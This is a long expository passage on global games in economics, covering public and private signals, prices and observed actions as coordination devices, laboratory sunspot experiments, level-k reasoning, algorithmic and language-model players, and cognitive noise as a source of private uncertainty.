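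The extra effect arises because the partner sees the same news. The player becomes slightly more optimistic about θ and also expects the partner to be more willing to invest. The partner reasons the same way, which makes investing safer still. Morris and Shin's "publicity multiplier" is the ratio of the full effect to the effect of the information alone.

The effect is strongest just before several equilibria appear. With a public error of 0.2, they appear when the private error reaches about 0.13. If the private error is 0.12 and y rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the required private signal falls by about 0.13, although the news itself justifies a change of only 0.004. With a private error of 0.01, even a rise in y from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the required signal by only about 0.008.

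Morris and Shin suggest that this could explain why financial markets appear to overreact when a central bank announces something most traders already know. Each trader learns from the announcement what the others have heard, so a strong reaction can be rational.

They also describe an indirect test by Michael Chwe, who studied the price of television advertising during the Super Bowl. Advertisers pay more per viewer for this large audience than for smaller ones. Chwe separated products whose buyers care what other people buy, such as the Apple Macintosh and beer, from products such as batteries, whose buyers don't. He found that sellers of the first kind were the ones who paid the premium for large audiences. This supports the idea that publicity has a value of its own when people want to coordinate, but it doesn't show whether the buyers face one equilibrium or several.

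### Market prices as public signals

So far the precision of the public signal has been fixed. Atkeson, in a *Comment* on an earlier paper by Morris and Shin, objected that this is unrealistic in the markets where economists most want to use global games, because prices there aggregate traders' private information and make it public.

His example is a crowd facing riot police. Rioters overwhelm the police and each get some loot if there are enough of them, and are arrested if there are too few. Each person has a private impression of how strong the police are, and with precise enough impressions the game has a single equilibrium. Suppose everyone can also see the price of an asset whose value depends on how much an insurance company must pay for the damage. If the price correctly reflects whether the riot will succeed, everyone can infer the outcome from it, and nobody has a reason to act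 on their own impression. The argument for a single equilibrium then fails because it depends on people having different beliefs.

Atkeson doubts that rioters check asset prices, but currency traders watch interest rates and the prices of currency options. Anyone who applies global games to a currency crisis therefore has to explain why these prices do not reveal whether the currency will fall.

Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, took up this challenge in 2006 with a model in which prices reveal some of the traders' information but not all of it. Their players can attack a regime, such as a currency peg, which falls if the share of players who attack is greater than its strength, θ. An attack costs c, and each attacker receives 1 if the regime falls. With a public signal of fixed precision, there is a single equilibrium for every value of that signal exactly when

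σ ≤ √(2π) × τ²,

or α²/β ≤ 2π. This is nearly the same condition as in the investment game.

Angeletos and Werning then replace the public signal with a price. Before deciding whether to attack, the players trade an asset that will pay θ. A trader with private signal x who sees the price p buys (x − p)/(rσ²) units, where r measures risk aversion. Traders with precise signals take larger positions because they are more confident. The private errors cancel out across the population, so total demand is (θ − p)/(rσ²).

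The supply of the asset is random, with standard deviation s, and nobody sees it. Without this randomness, everyone could work out θ from the price. Setting demand equal to supply gives a price that equals θ plus an error with standard deviation

r × s × σ².

Halving the error in the private signals therefore reduces the error in the price to a quarter. Public precision grows so quickly that better private information eventually brings several equilibria back. This happens when

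s²σ³ < 1/(r²√(2π)).

The table shows an example in which r × s = 10. The third column lists the largest private error that would leave a single equilibrium, given the error in the price.

| Private error σ | Error in the price | Largest private error for a single equilibrium | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | One |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Several |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0016 | Several |

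If the error in the public signal stayed at 0.4, every row would have one equilibrium. When the price is the public signal, shrinking the noise toward zero no longer selects one outcome. For any θ between 0 and 1, there is then an equilibrium in which the regime almost certainly falls and another in which it almost certainly survives.

In a simpler example without a market, one randomly chosen person announces their private signal on a talk show that everyone watches. The public signal then has the same error, σ, as each private signal, and there are several equilibria if σ < 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. When people observe θ more accurately, the broadcast becomes more useful for coordination.

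### How much depends on the market

Angeletos and Werning acknowledge that the result depends on how prices aggregate information. Better private signals restore multiple equilibria in the limit only if public precision grows faster than the square root of private precision. This may not happen if the asset's payoff also depends on something unrelated to θ. Even traders who know θ almost exactly then face risk, so they limit their positions, and the price never becomes fully precise.

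Suppose that in the example above the asset pays θ plus an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the price then cannot fall below 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, and all three rows of the table have a single equilibrium. The strength of Atkeson's objection therefore depends partly on whether traders can buy an asset whose value closely follows the fundamentals of the crisis.

Angeletos and Werning show that if the asset's payment depends on the attack itself, as the value of a country's shares might, sufficiently precise private signals produce several equilibria even with this kind of extra risk. A higher price then makes players less inclined to attack, and a smaller attack raises the asset's payment. The higher payment can make traders want more of the asset even though it costs more, so demand can equal supply at three different prices.

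Even when the equilibrium is unique, better private information can make crises less predictable. In the model where the asset pays θ, traders with more precise signals put more weight on the price when deciding whether to attack, so the asset's random supply has more influence on whether the regime falls. With a public signal of fixed precision, this influence would disappear as private signals improved.

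Tsyvinski, Mukherji and Hellwig (2006), in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which the market determines the interest rate. The interest rate affects what speculators give up by attacking, can influence how willing the central bank is to defend the peg, and makes some of the traders' private information public. Except in special cases, adding noisy private signals does not remove the multiple equilibria. In a working paper version, Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005), this result holds when the supply of domestic assets responds strongly enough to the interest rate and random changes in the supply of bonds are small.

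These models weaken the claim that multiple equilibria result only from the unrealistic assumption of common knowledge, since in each of them traders have different private information and nobody knows the state exactly. But they don't show that real currency markets have multiple equilibria. That depends on quantities such as the random supply of assets, which economists can't easily measure.

### Watching what others do

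People in a crisis can also watch each other directly. Depositors see queues outside a bank, and protesters see how many others have come. Angeletos and Werning study this by removing the asset market and letting everyone see a noisy public signal of how many players are attacking. If the error in this signal has standard deviation s on their scale, its value as information about θ is the same as that of a public signal with error s × σ. Several equilibria exist if

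s²σ < 1/√(2π).

More precise private signals again make it more likely that there are several equilibria. When players know θ well, they act on that knowledge, so the size of the attack reveals more about θ.

Oddly, players in the model respond to a signal of an attack that includes their own simultaneous choices. Angeletos and Werning regard this as a simple way to represent people who can revise their decisions. They obtained similar results from a version in which one group moves first and a second group sees a noisy signal of the first group's actions.

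A private signal of other people's actions can also bring back several equilibria. In the simplest version of the model in *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021), each player privately sees the share of people attacking minus the strength of the regime, with a normally distributed error. Several equilibria exist if the precision of this signal is above 2π, which means the error has a standard deviation below about 0.40. Depositors outside a bank would need to judge the difference between the size of the queue and the bank's strength to within roughly 40 percent of all depositors, so a rough impression can be enough.

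When more people join the queue, others notice and join too, so both a long queue and a short one can sustain themselves. Private signals about θ do not have this effect, because they don't change when people's behaviour does.

This result depends on people being able to leave the queue as well as join it. Grafenhofer and Kuhle contrast it with models in which earlier players can't reverse their actions and later players observe those actions privately. The earlier actions are then just more evidence about θ, so precise private signals of them lead to a single equilibrium, as in an ordinary global game.

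Open disagreement can work in the other direction. In Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, players begin with different expectations of θ, and everyone knows how widely those expectations vary. Let d be the standard deviation of the players' initial expectations, and let α now be the precision that each player attaches to their own. In the attack game, the equilibrium is unique whatever the average expectation is if and only if

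β/α² + d² ≥ 1/(2π).

If d is 0, the condition is the same as before. If d is above about 0.40, there is a single equilibrium however precise the private signals are. According to Kuhle, this is because strong disagreement leaves few people with moderate views, and only they would change their action based on what they expect others to do. The same effect appears when Kuhle adds public signals of fixed precision, market prices or signals of other people's actions. A market's outcome may therefore be more predictable when analysts publish very different forecasts than when they all agree.

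### Do people follow public messages in experiments?

It is hard to tell from market data whether an economy has one equilibrium or several. Hélène Rey, in a response to Morris and Shin published alongside Atkeson's, points out that the condition for a single equilibrium depends on the actual precision of both public and private information, so knowing which is more precise is not enough. It is also unclear what counts as a private signal in practice. It might be inside information, or the different impressions traders form after reading the same news. Rey suggested looking for natural experiments, such as the opening of a futures market that makes traders' information public.

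In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the precision of both the public and private signals. Heinemann and Moradi (2018), in *Sunspots in Global Games*, gave subjects a sunspot, which is a public message unrelated to the payoffs, instead of a public signal about the state. Players can use a sunspot to choose between several equilibria, but it should have no effect in a game with only one.

The experiment had 176 subjects in 22 groups of eight. Action A paid 33 points. Action B paid 58 points if at least θ members of the group chose it, and 8 points otherwise. The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 2.5. In eight groups it announced θ. In six groups each subject saw θ with a private error of 0.5, and in the other eight the private error was 2.

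Before choosing, a subject could pay 1 point to read a message that recommended either A or B. The computer chose the recommendation at random with equal probability, and everyone who paid saw the same one. The instructions explained this. Subjects also guessed how many members of their group would read the message, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each session had 12 or 15 rounds, and each round had ten different values of θ.

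A subject who uses the message sensibly chooses B at low values of θ, where B needs few people, and A at high values, and pays for the message and follows it only at values in between. When θ is announced and is between 1 and 8, it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow the message. But if subjects instead have private signals that are precise enough, iterated elimination leaves a strategy of ignoring the message, even if reading it is free.

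In seven of the 22 groups, following the message was the most likely choice for some range of signals during at least part of the session. Three of these were among the eight groups that knew θ, two were among the six with the smaller private error, and two were among the eight with the larger one. Only two of the seven, one with each level of private error, had such a range throughout the session. The other 15 groups switched directly from B to A.

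Overall, subjects followed the message in about 10 percent of their decisions, falling from 15 percent in the first three rounds to 7.5 percent in the last three. The message therefore had limited influence, but it kept that influence when subjects received private signals. This agrees with what Heinemann and colleagues found in 2004, that private signals and an announced state lead to similar behaviour.

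On average, subjects expected 1.79 members of their group to follow the message, but only 0.87 did. Heinemann and Moradi think people followed it because they feared others would. In their version of the theory, each player believes that a fixed share of the others follow the message whatever their private signals are. Even if no such followers exist, this belief allows the message to determine whether B succeeds when θ is in a middle range, so reading it makes sense there. If the message is free, the width of this range, measured as a share of the group, approaches the believed share of followers as the private noise vanishes. Experience did little to correct the mistaken beliefs, perhaps because the experimenters did not tell subjects during the session how many people had read the message.

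The two levels of private error are not a good test of the 2π condition, because the larger one puts groups very close to the threshold. With θ expressed as a share of the group, α²/β is about 0.4 with the smaller error and 6.6 with the larger one, while the threshold for a very large population is 6.28. With only eight players, that threshold is approximate. The two groups that followed the message despite precise signals are clearer evidence against the standard theory.

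With the noisier signals, subjects considered following the message over a range of signals about three times as wide as in the other two treatments. The share of strategies in which the subject followed the message over a middle range rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent during these sessions, but fell from 27 percent to below 20 percent when θ was announced. But Heinemann and Moradi did not find the changes in cutoffs that their model predicts. They also kept the precision of the prior fixed and did not compare a treatment that clearly met the condition with one that clearly did not. A direct test of the condition would need that comparison, with enough groups to show whether groups settle on a wider range of cutoffs when theory allows several.

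Another experiment, which does not use a global game, shows more clearly what makes a message powerful. In *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017), two subjects each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were. Any number was an equilibrium if both chose it, but 50 was the safest choice for someone who had no idea what the other would do. Before choosing, subjects saw random signals of either 0 or 100, which had no effect on the payoffs.

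When both subjects saw only the same public signal, they reliably learned to choose the number it showed, even though this equilibrium is as far as possible from the safe choice. Private signals should have had no influence, because a player's best reply is the number they expect their partner to choose on average, which pulls both players towards a number that does not depend on their own signals. But some groups followed private signals when these were highly correlated. When subjects saw public and private signals together, they followed the public one less, and some groups failed to coordinate at all.

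People therefore respond not only to public information that theory says they can coordinate on, but also to signals that are merely likely to match what others have seen. Payoffs also mattered in earlier experiments that Fehr and colleagues describe. In a bank-run game studied by Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Hua Jiang, random messages affected behaviour only when the efficient choice was also risky, which left subjects highly uncertain about what others would do. In another experiment, where one equilibrium without the message was both efficient and the safest, subjects did not coordinate on the message.

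## Do players need many levels of reasoning to reach the predicted threshold?

In the investment game with σ = 0.01, players would have to reason through more than a hundred rounds of iterated elimination to bring the bounds close to ½. The first three rounds determine only what players do at signals below 0.05 and above 0.95. Yet most laboratory subjects use a threshold from the first round of play, and some groups settle close to the predicted one.

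Other experiments suggest that people reason through only a few steps. In 1995 Rosemarie Nagel asked subjects to name a number from 0 to 100 and gave a prize to whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds, someone who expects an average of 50 should name 33, someone who expects the others to name 33 should name 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. According to *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024), Nagel's subjects clustered around one or two steps. In a later experiment by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, 84 percent of subjects made choices that fit three steps or fewer.

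In *Bounded rationality in games*, Kneeland used ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on one neighbour's choice, to study why people depart from equilibrium. She estimated whether each subject was rational, believed that others were rational, and held beliefs consistent with what others did. Together these conditions are sufficient for Nash equilibrium, and no subject met all three. Inconsistent beliefs were a more likely cause of the departures than irrationality.

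### Level-k reasoning in the investment game

Level-k reasoning is a model of people who take a limited number of reasoning steps. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others. A level-1 player plays the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player plays the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. Theorists usually assume that level-0 players don't exist and that level-1 players only imagine them.

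Suppose a level-0 player in the investment game invests with probability p whatever their signal. A level-1 player with signal x then expects to earn x − (1 − p) by investing, so they use the cutoff 1 − p. A level-2 player uses the best reply to that cutoff, b(1 − p), and a level-3 player uses b(b(1 − p)). The table shows the results for three values of p.

| Level-0 invests with probability | Noise, σ | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
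|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

If level-0 players invest half the time, one step of reasoning leads to the predicted threshold, and further steps don't change it. People who choose that threshold may therefore have reasoned one step or many. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) states the general condition that an observer can infer a player's level only from a game in which different levels choose different actions.

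With any other starting assumption, a few steps of reasoning don't lead to ½. If p is 0.8 and σ is 0.01, a level-3 player's cutoff is still 0.22. If level-0 players always invest and σ is 0.1, the cutoffs for levels 1 to 3 are 0, 0.148 and 0.245, the same as the lower bounds after the first three rounds of elimination. Iterated elimination leads to ½ from any starting point, but only if players can continue for enough rounds.

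In larger groups, the result also depends on how "random" level-0 behaviour is defined. Suppose an attack needs 80 percent of a large crowd. If each person tosses a coin, about half attack and the attack almost certainly fails, but if every share of attackers is equally likely, it succeeds 20 percent of the time. Helland and colleagues point out that the second assumption gives level-1 players Laplacian beliefs, which lead them to the equilibrium.

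Limited reasoning also changes the prediction in the electronic mail game. Suppose level-0 players always invest. A level-1 player 2 stays out after receiving no message, because θ is probably −0.4, but invests after receiving one. With each further level, players stay out one step further along the chain of messages. A level-3 player 2 therefore stays out after zero or one message and invests after two or more, whereas players with unlimited reasoning never invest.

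### Fitting the model to the currency game

Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, used level-k reasoning to explain Heinemann and colleagues' results with announced states and private signals. She argues that models with limited reasoning predict that players use thresholds, respond to changes in payoffs as observed, and behave differently under the two kinds of information. She also argues that equilibrium theory mispredicts how public and private information help people coordinate.

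The investment game shows how level-k reasoning can produce such a difference. Suppose again that level-0 players invest 80 percent of the time. If both players know θ, a level-1 player invests when θ is above 0.20. A level-2 player knows exactly when a level-1 partner invests, so she also does best by investing above 0.20, and the same holds for all higher levels. With private signals and σ = 0.1, the cutoffs rise from 0.20 at level 1 to 0.34 at level 3. Announcing the state therefore lowers the average cutoff and makes players' cutoffs more alike. In the currency game, announcing Y did lower the average cutoff.

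The explanation only works if level-0 players take more risk than they would by choosing at random. Helland and colleagues report that Kneeland assumed this, and that her model fitted the data better than equilibrium did. The ⅔ rule, which had fitted the same data best, is also a form of level-1 reasoning, in which level-0 players choose B two thirds of the time. But Heinemann and colleagues had chosen ⅔ to fit the data, and a model with adjustable level-0 behaviour can fit data more easily than one that allows a single cutoff.

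Some independent evidence supports the assumption. Helland and colleagues cite evidence that people's first choices in coordination games lean towards the payoff-dominant action. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, conclude that people's first responses to games often depart systematically from equilibrium, and that level-k models often predict those responses better than equilibrium does. But Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, found that the accuracy of level-k predictions changed considerably when they varied how much players wanted to match each other and whether players had the same information.

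### Why noisier signals can make people cautious

Helland and colleagues used level-k reasoning to explain why first-round cutoffs in their version of the currency game were higher with signal errors of up to 20 than with errors of up to 10, although the theory predicted the opposite. When the eight groups in each condition are ranked by cutoff, the group with noisier signals has the higher cutoff at every rank. The lowest cutoffs were 31.8 with the noisier signals and 22.8 with the more precise ones, and the highest were 51.5 and 44.8.

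As in Szkup and Trevino's game, noise encourages attacks in equilibrium because attacks tend to succeed when they are worth most. Level-k reasoning adds an effect in the opposite direction. A level-2 player wants to attack if level-1 players attack readily, but noise makes it harder to rely on them. Suppose the state is 34, where an attack needs eight of the ten players. With the more precise signals, everyone sees at least 24, which is above level-1 players' estimated cutoff of about 21, so they all attack and succeed. With the noisier signals, some players see as little as 14, and each level-1 player attacks with a probability of only 79 percent. The seven others an attacker needs then join only 71 percent of the time, so a level-2 player needs a higher signal to attack.

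In the investment game with a flat prior, noise doesn't change the equilibrium cutoff, which isolates this effect. If level-0 players invest 80 percent of the time, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the level-2 cutoff from 0.21 to 0.28. If they invest only 20 percent of the time, the same change lowers it from 0.79 to 0.72. The effect fades at high levels because neighbouring levels use almost the same cutoff. Noise can thus reverse the predicted change only if many people reason through few steps and expect level-0 players to take risks.

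To test whether the effect is large enough, Helland and colleagues fitted a mixture of level-1, level-2 and equilibrium players to the 1,600 choices from the first round. They assumed that level-0 players always attack and that everyone is moderately risk-averse. The estimated shares and cutoffs were:

| Type of player | Share | Cutoff, error up to 10 | Cutoff, error up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 22% | 20.6 | 22.4 |
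| Level 2 | 56% | 33.8 | 42.7 |
| Equilibrium | 22% | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| **Average in the model** | | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| **Average observed** | | 37.1 | 42.8 |

The model reproduces the direction and size of the change while keeping the share of each type the same in both conditions. Level-2 players account for most of the change. In more than 95 percent of 1,000 simulated sessions, the model also produced the opposite of the equilibrium prediction.

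However, the fit depends on risk aversion. Level-0 players who always attack make the cutoffs of levels 1 and 2 very low, and risk aversion raises them to the cutoffs that subjects used. Without risk aversion, the estimated model classifies 71 percent of subjects as equilibrium players, and its average cutoff falls from 37.1 to 35.0 as noise increases. Risk aversion alone cannot reverse the fall that equilibrium predicts, but it nearly removes it, so a small level-k effect is enough to reverse it.

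The estimated depth of reasoning is also uncertain. If the model assumes that level-0 players attack with 80 percent probability instead of always, the estimated share of level-1 players rises from 22 to 82 percent and the share of level-2 players falls to zero. The reversal remains, with average cutoffs of 41.4 and 44.2. In about 94 percent of choices in the main model, players don't strictly follow their type's cutoff and are only more likely to pick the action with the higher expected payoff. The data therefore support the general mechanism better than any particular number of reasoning steps.

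A fixed level-0 assumption does not explain Szkup and Trevino's results as easily. With σ = 1, a risk-neutral level-1 player chooses the observed average cutoff of 27.4 if they expect their partner to take the risk about two thirds of the time. With σ = 20, the same expectation leads to a cutoff of about 23, and the cutoffs of higher-level players fall from there towards the equilibrium of 18.7. Subjects' average cutoff at that noise level was 36.2. The high prior mean in this game makes noise much more encouraging than in the currency game. A level-k account would need strong risk aversion or a level-0 assumption that changes with the noise, as optimism does in the sentiments model.

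### Learning the threshold from experience

Players may also reach a threshold without reasoning about each other's beliefs. *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"*, a set of lecture slides, points out that playing an equilibrium on the first attempt requires more thought than learning to play one. Each player needs an accurate model of how the others decide when there are no precedents, but can observe what they do once the players have experience.

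In 2008 Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart proposed that people judge a new game by what happened in similar past games. Suppose two players have seen many projects and both invest only when θ is above a threshold k. Investing has earned θ in projects slightly above k and would have earned θ − 1 in projects slightly below it. A player who faces a project at k and averages these results expects to earn about k − ½. If k is above ½, investing looks worthwhile, so the player starts investing at slightly lower values. This improves the partner's results at those values, and the threshold moves down towards ½. If k starts below ½, the threshold moves up.

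This process needs no private noise, so it could explain why groups behave similarly whether the state is announced or players receive private signals. Steiner and Stewart showed that this kind of learning can spread an action from one game to similar games until a single outcome remains. That outcome isn't always the one a global game selects.

*Inertial Coordination Games* (2024) studies players who respond to what others did in the previous period. In a case modelled on a global game, the threshold eventually reaches the risk-dominant one, whatever players did at first. Something similar happens in the investment game if each player plays the best reply to the partner's last cutoff. With σ = 0.1 and a first cutoff of 0.20, the next two cutoffs are 0.28 and 0.34, which match levels 2 and 3 in the table above. After a few rounds, learners can therefore choose the same cutoffs as people who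 reason through several levels, but in the first round they have no earlier play to learn from.

Learning within the experiment cannot be the whole explanation. Most subjects in the currency game already used thresholds in the first round, and Helland and colleagues found the reversed effect of noise in the first round too, before anyone had received feedback. The gap between their two conditions later narrowed, so experience did change the pattern.

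Behavior in later rounds gives mixed support for learning. In Cabrales and colleagues' game, subjects with private hints moved to the predicted action gradually. They gave up the risky action first at the hints where it was dominated. Both learning and elimination would suggest this pattern. But in the currency game at T = 50, average cutoffs stayed below the prediction even in sessions of 40 rounds. In the stag hunts with changing payoffs, 100 rounds brought groups closer to the efficient outcome than to the risk-dominant one. People who simply average past payoffs would not behave this way, although people who take risks to encourage the rest of their group might.

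How players respond to history can also help separate the explanations. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that equilibrium strategies depend on the current state and not on past outcomes, so a player whose choices change with irrelevant history is probably extrapolating. History did affect Heinemann and colleagues' subjects. With private signals and T = 20, their average cutoff was lower if they had played with T = 50 first. This is evidence against equilibrium play, but weaker evidence against reasoning, because a thoughtful player would also use the past to predict what others will do.

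### Algorithms and language models as players

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, studied learning without beliefs about beliefs by having pairs of Q-learning algorithms play Szkup and Trevino's investment game. Each algorithm starts with no knowledge of the game. It divides the possible signals into ranges and keeps a running average of what each action has earned in each range. At first it mostly tries actions at random, and later it usually picks the action with the higher average.

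The algorithms learned threshold strategies. The table shows their thresholds when each new payoff had a weight of 1 or 10 percent in the running average and signals were divided into 90 ranges.

| Noise, σ | Predicted cutoff | Human average | Algorithms, weight 1% | Algorithms, weight 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 | 35.6 | 41.8 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 | 26.8 | 63.2 |

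With precise signals and slow learning, the algorithms settled almost exactly at the predicted threshold, so long chains of reasoning are not necessary to reach it. With noisier signals, the threshold fell, but by less than the theory predicts. When recent payoffs counted for more, noise made the algorithms more cautious, as Helland and colleagues found in people. A few losses can then make an algorithm avoid the risky action at a given signal, so it rarely gets the evidence that would change its estimate.

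Yang's simulations are not a realistic model of how laboratory subjects learn. In the main simulations, an algorithm still chose at random 37 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds. Szkup and Trevino's subjects played only 50 rounds and showed the reversed pattern from the start.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared Q-learning algorithms with large language models. The programs acted as investors who could withdraw from a fund early or wait, and waiting became less attractive as others withdrew. When the programs knew the fund's fundamentals and there was no risk of default, the Q-learning algorithms settled on a sharp threshold at the risk-dominant point. The language models behaved as the theory predicts where one action was dominant. In the range with several equilibria, however, some withdrew and others stayed, because models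 with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do.

When the language models instead received slightly different private signals, their beliefs about each other became more alike and their choices clustered around the theoretical threshold, even without repeated play. Under the same conditions, the Q-learning algorithms withdrew more often than was efficient, and default risk made them too cautious even when the signals contained no noise. Anand and colleagues attribute the effect of default risk to the algorithms exploring too little after bad outcomes to correct what they had learned from them.

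The language models' results fit the idea that private signals help players form similar beliefs, but they don't show how many steps of reasoning the models used. Anand and colleagues inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, which may leave out part of what determined a choice. They also argue that the models weren't just repeating solutions from their training data, because the models' choices differed when there were several equilibria. This argument is less convincing for the game with private signals, where a model repeating the textbook solution would also choose the theoretical threshold.

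## Can imprecise perception supply the private noise?

Groups in the currency game behaved much the same whether they knew the state or received private signals. This may be because people never perceive a number exactly, even when it is displayed on a screen. If each player's impression of the state contains its own small error, the payoffs are not common knowledge, and the argument for a single equilibrium can apply even if the experimenter sends no private signals. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, tested this explanation by varying how precisely people were expected to perceive the same payoffs.

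### Reading a number and judging its size

People can read "64" and repeat it without error, but to judge how it compares with another amount, they often rely on a rougher sense of magnitude. Cognitive noise is the random error in such mental representations. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people asked to quickly pick the larger of two digits made more mistakes when the digits were closer in value. In Frydman and Nunnari's model, each player acts on an impression equal to θ plus an error that is independent of the other player's error.

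Efficient coding is the hypothesis that the brain adapts its limited capacity to the values it usually encounters. In the model, the mind represents payoffs on an internal scale of limited length, and the error on that scale has a fixed size. If payoffs vary between 50 and 60, the scale has to cover only 10 points. If they vary between 15 and 95, it has to cover 80, so the same error on the scale corresponds to eight times as many points of payoff. The standard deviation of the perceptual error is then

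ω × σ_θ,

where σ_θ is the standard deviation of θ and ω (omega) measures how limited the person's capacity is. Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, use the same principle to explain why seemingly irrelevant features of a situation affect individual choices.

### The same game in a narrow and a wide range

Frydman and Nunnari recruited 300 people online to play a game in which a safe action paid θ. Investing paid 63 if the partner also invested and 47 otherwise, so a higher θ makes people less willing to invest. When θ is between 47 and 63, the game has one equilibrium in which both players invest and another in which both play safe. The first is efficient throughout this range, but the risk-dominant action switches from investing to playing safe as θ rises past 55.

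Each subject played 300 rounds, with a new random partner every time. Both partners saw the same θ, written as a two-digit number. θ came from a normal distribution with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 20 for half of the subjects and about 4.5 for the other half. The instructions didn't describe the distribution, so subjects could learn about it only from the numbers they saw. They never learned what their partners had chosen or what they had earned.

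With small perceptual errors, the theory predicts that players invest when their impression of θ is below 55. The probability of investing at a given θ is then

Φ((55 − θ) / (ω × σ_θ)).

Investment should therefore fall more gradually around 55 when θ comes from the wide distribution. Without efficient coding, the distribution should make no difference in this game, because perceptual errors would be the same size and the cutoff would be 55 in both conditions.

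Frydman and Nunnari left out the first 30 rounds, when subjects were still getting used to the numbers, and compared choices only at values of θ from 47 to 63.

| | Narrow distribution | Wide distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in investment for each extra point of θ | 6.2 percentage points | 4.0 percentage points |
| Fall implied by the fitted model with a cutoff of 55 | About 7 points | About 2 points |
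| Estimated investment at θ = 55 | 58% | 62% |
| Pairs who chose the same action | 63.8% | 60.5% |

The distribution changed behaviour in the predicted direction, although the payoffs at each θ were identical. The effect grew during the session, as it should if people adapt gradually. But the difference between the slopes was much smaller than strictly proportional coding implies, and pairs matched their actions only slightly more often in the narrow condition.

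Subjects received no feedback, so learning from results cannot explain the difference. Practice with particular numbers could matter, since subjects in the narrow condition saw values near 55 more often. Frydman and Nunnari therefore compared choices made after subjects had seen the same θ equally often, three to six times, and still found the difference. Subjects in the wide condition also took longer to decide at the same θ, which makes lower effort a less likely explanation.

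The errors may not be small enough to leave a single equilibrium. People in the narrow condition learn that θ is usually close to 55, and this shared expectation works like a public signal. In Frydman and Nunnari's model, a single threshold equilibrium in this condition then requires ω to be below about 0.88. Their estimate from all the choices is 1.06, a value at which the model allows several thresholds. However, the estimate treats all randomness in behaviour as misperception, so the true perceptual error may still be small enough.

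Frydman and Nunnari argue more broadly that market prices and government announcements need not bring back multiple equilibria, because each person also perceives public information with error. But their experiment did not include a separate public signal, and in their model, shared information can still support several equilibria if it is precise compared with people's impressions.

### A computer as the partner

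Choices may look random because subjects misperceive θ or because they are unsure about their partner. To separate these causes, Frydman and Nunnari had 100 new subjects play with a computer and told them its rule, which was to invest whenever θ was below 55 and play safe otherwise. Subjects therefore didn't have to guess the computer's preferences or reasoning, and their best strategy was to follow the same rule.

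For subjects paired with a computer, θ was drawn from the wide distribution. When θ was between 47 and 63, excluding 55, 15.2 percent of their choices broke the rule of investing only below 55, compared with 31.8 percent of choices by subjects with human partners in the wide condition. Frydman and Nunnari attribute the errors that remained with the computer to perception, and so conclude that perception accounts for about half of the noise in play between people.

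Their calculation counts every departure from the cutoff of 55 as noise, even when someone with a human partner invests at 58 or 60 in a deliberate attempt to reach the efficient equilibrium. The share attributed to perception also depends on the range of θ used. Over all values, the error rates were 11.8 percent with the computer and 17.7 percent with people, so perception would account for two thirds of the noise. Frydman and Nunnari caution that the exact share may not apply elsewhere.

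Some of the errors with the computer also look more like lapses of attention than misjudged numbers. According to the fitted regressions, subjects chose wrongly 17 to 20 percent of the time when θ was one point from 55, and still 12 or 13 percent of the time when it was eight points away. If everyone had the same normally distributed perceptual error, an error large enough to explain the mistakes at 54 and 56 would cause almost none at 47 and 63. The overall figures imply an error rate of about 10 percent even outside this range. Large differences in precision between subjects could explain part of the pattern, and 78 percent of subjects made more errors close to 55 than further away. But one half is probably too high an estimate of the share due to perception alone.

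Perceptual errors can remove equilibria only if players also expect each other to make them. In a third experiment, 300 people quickly judged whether numbers were above or below 55, then estimated how accurate the other participants had been. They expected more mistakes at 54 than at 47. Those who had seen the wide distribution expected more mistakes at 54 than those who had seen the narrow one did. These results support the assumption that people know others are imprecise. However, the experiment measured only one level of belief, and the theory requires common knowledge of the imprecision.

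### Errors of perception and errors of choice

In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players see the payoffs exactly but make errors when they choose. Each player picks an action with a probability that rises with its expected payoff, and has correct beliefs about the other players' probabilities. In Frydman and Nunnari's game, the probability p of investing must solve

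p = Φ((47 + 16p − θ) / (√2 × σ_Q)).

The expected payoff from investing is 47 + 16p, and σ_Q is the size of the random disturbance to each action's payoff when a player chooses.

Small perceptual errors leave a single equilibrium, but small choice errors leave several because both players still know exactly which game they are playing. At θ = 55, the equation for p has three solutions when σ_Q is below about 4.5 and only one when it is larger. Woodford (2025) makes the general point in *Cognitive Imprecision and Strategic Interaction* that only errors in representing the situation break common knowledge of the game.

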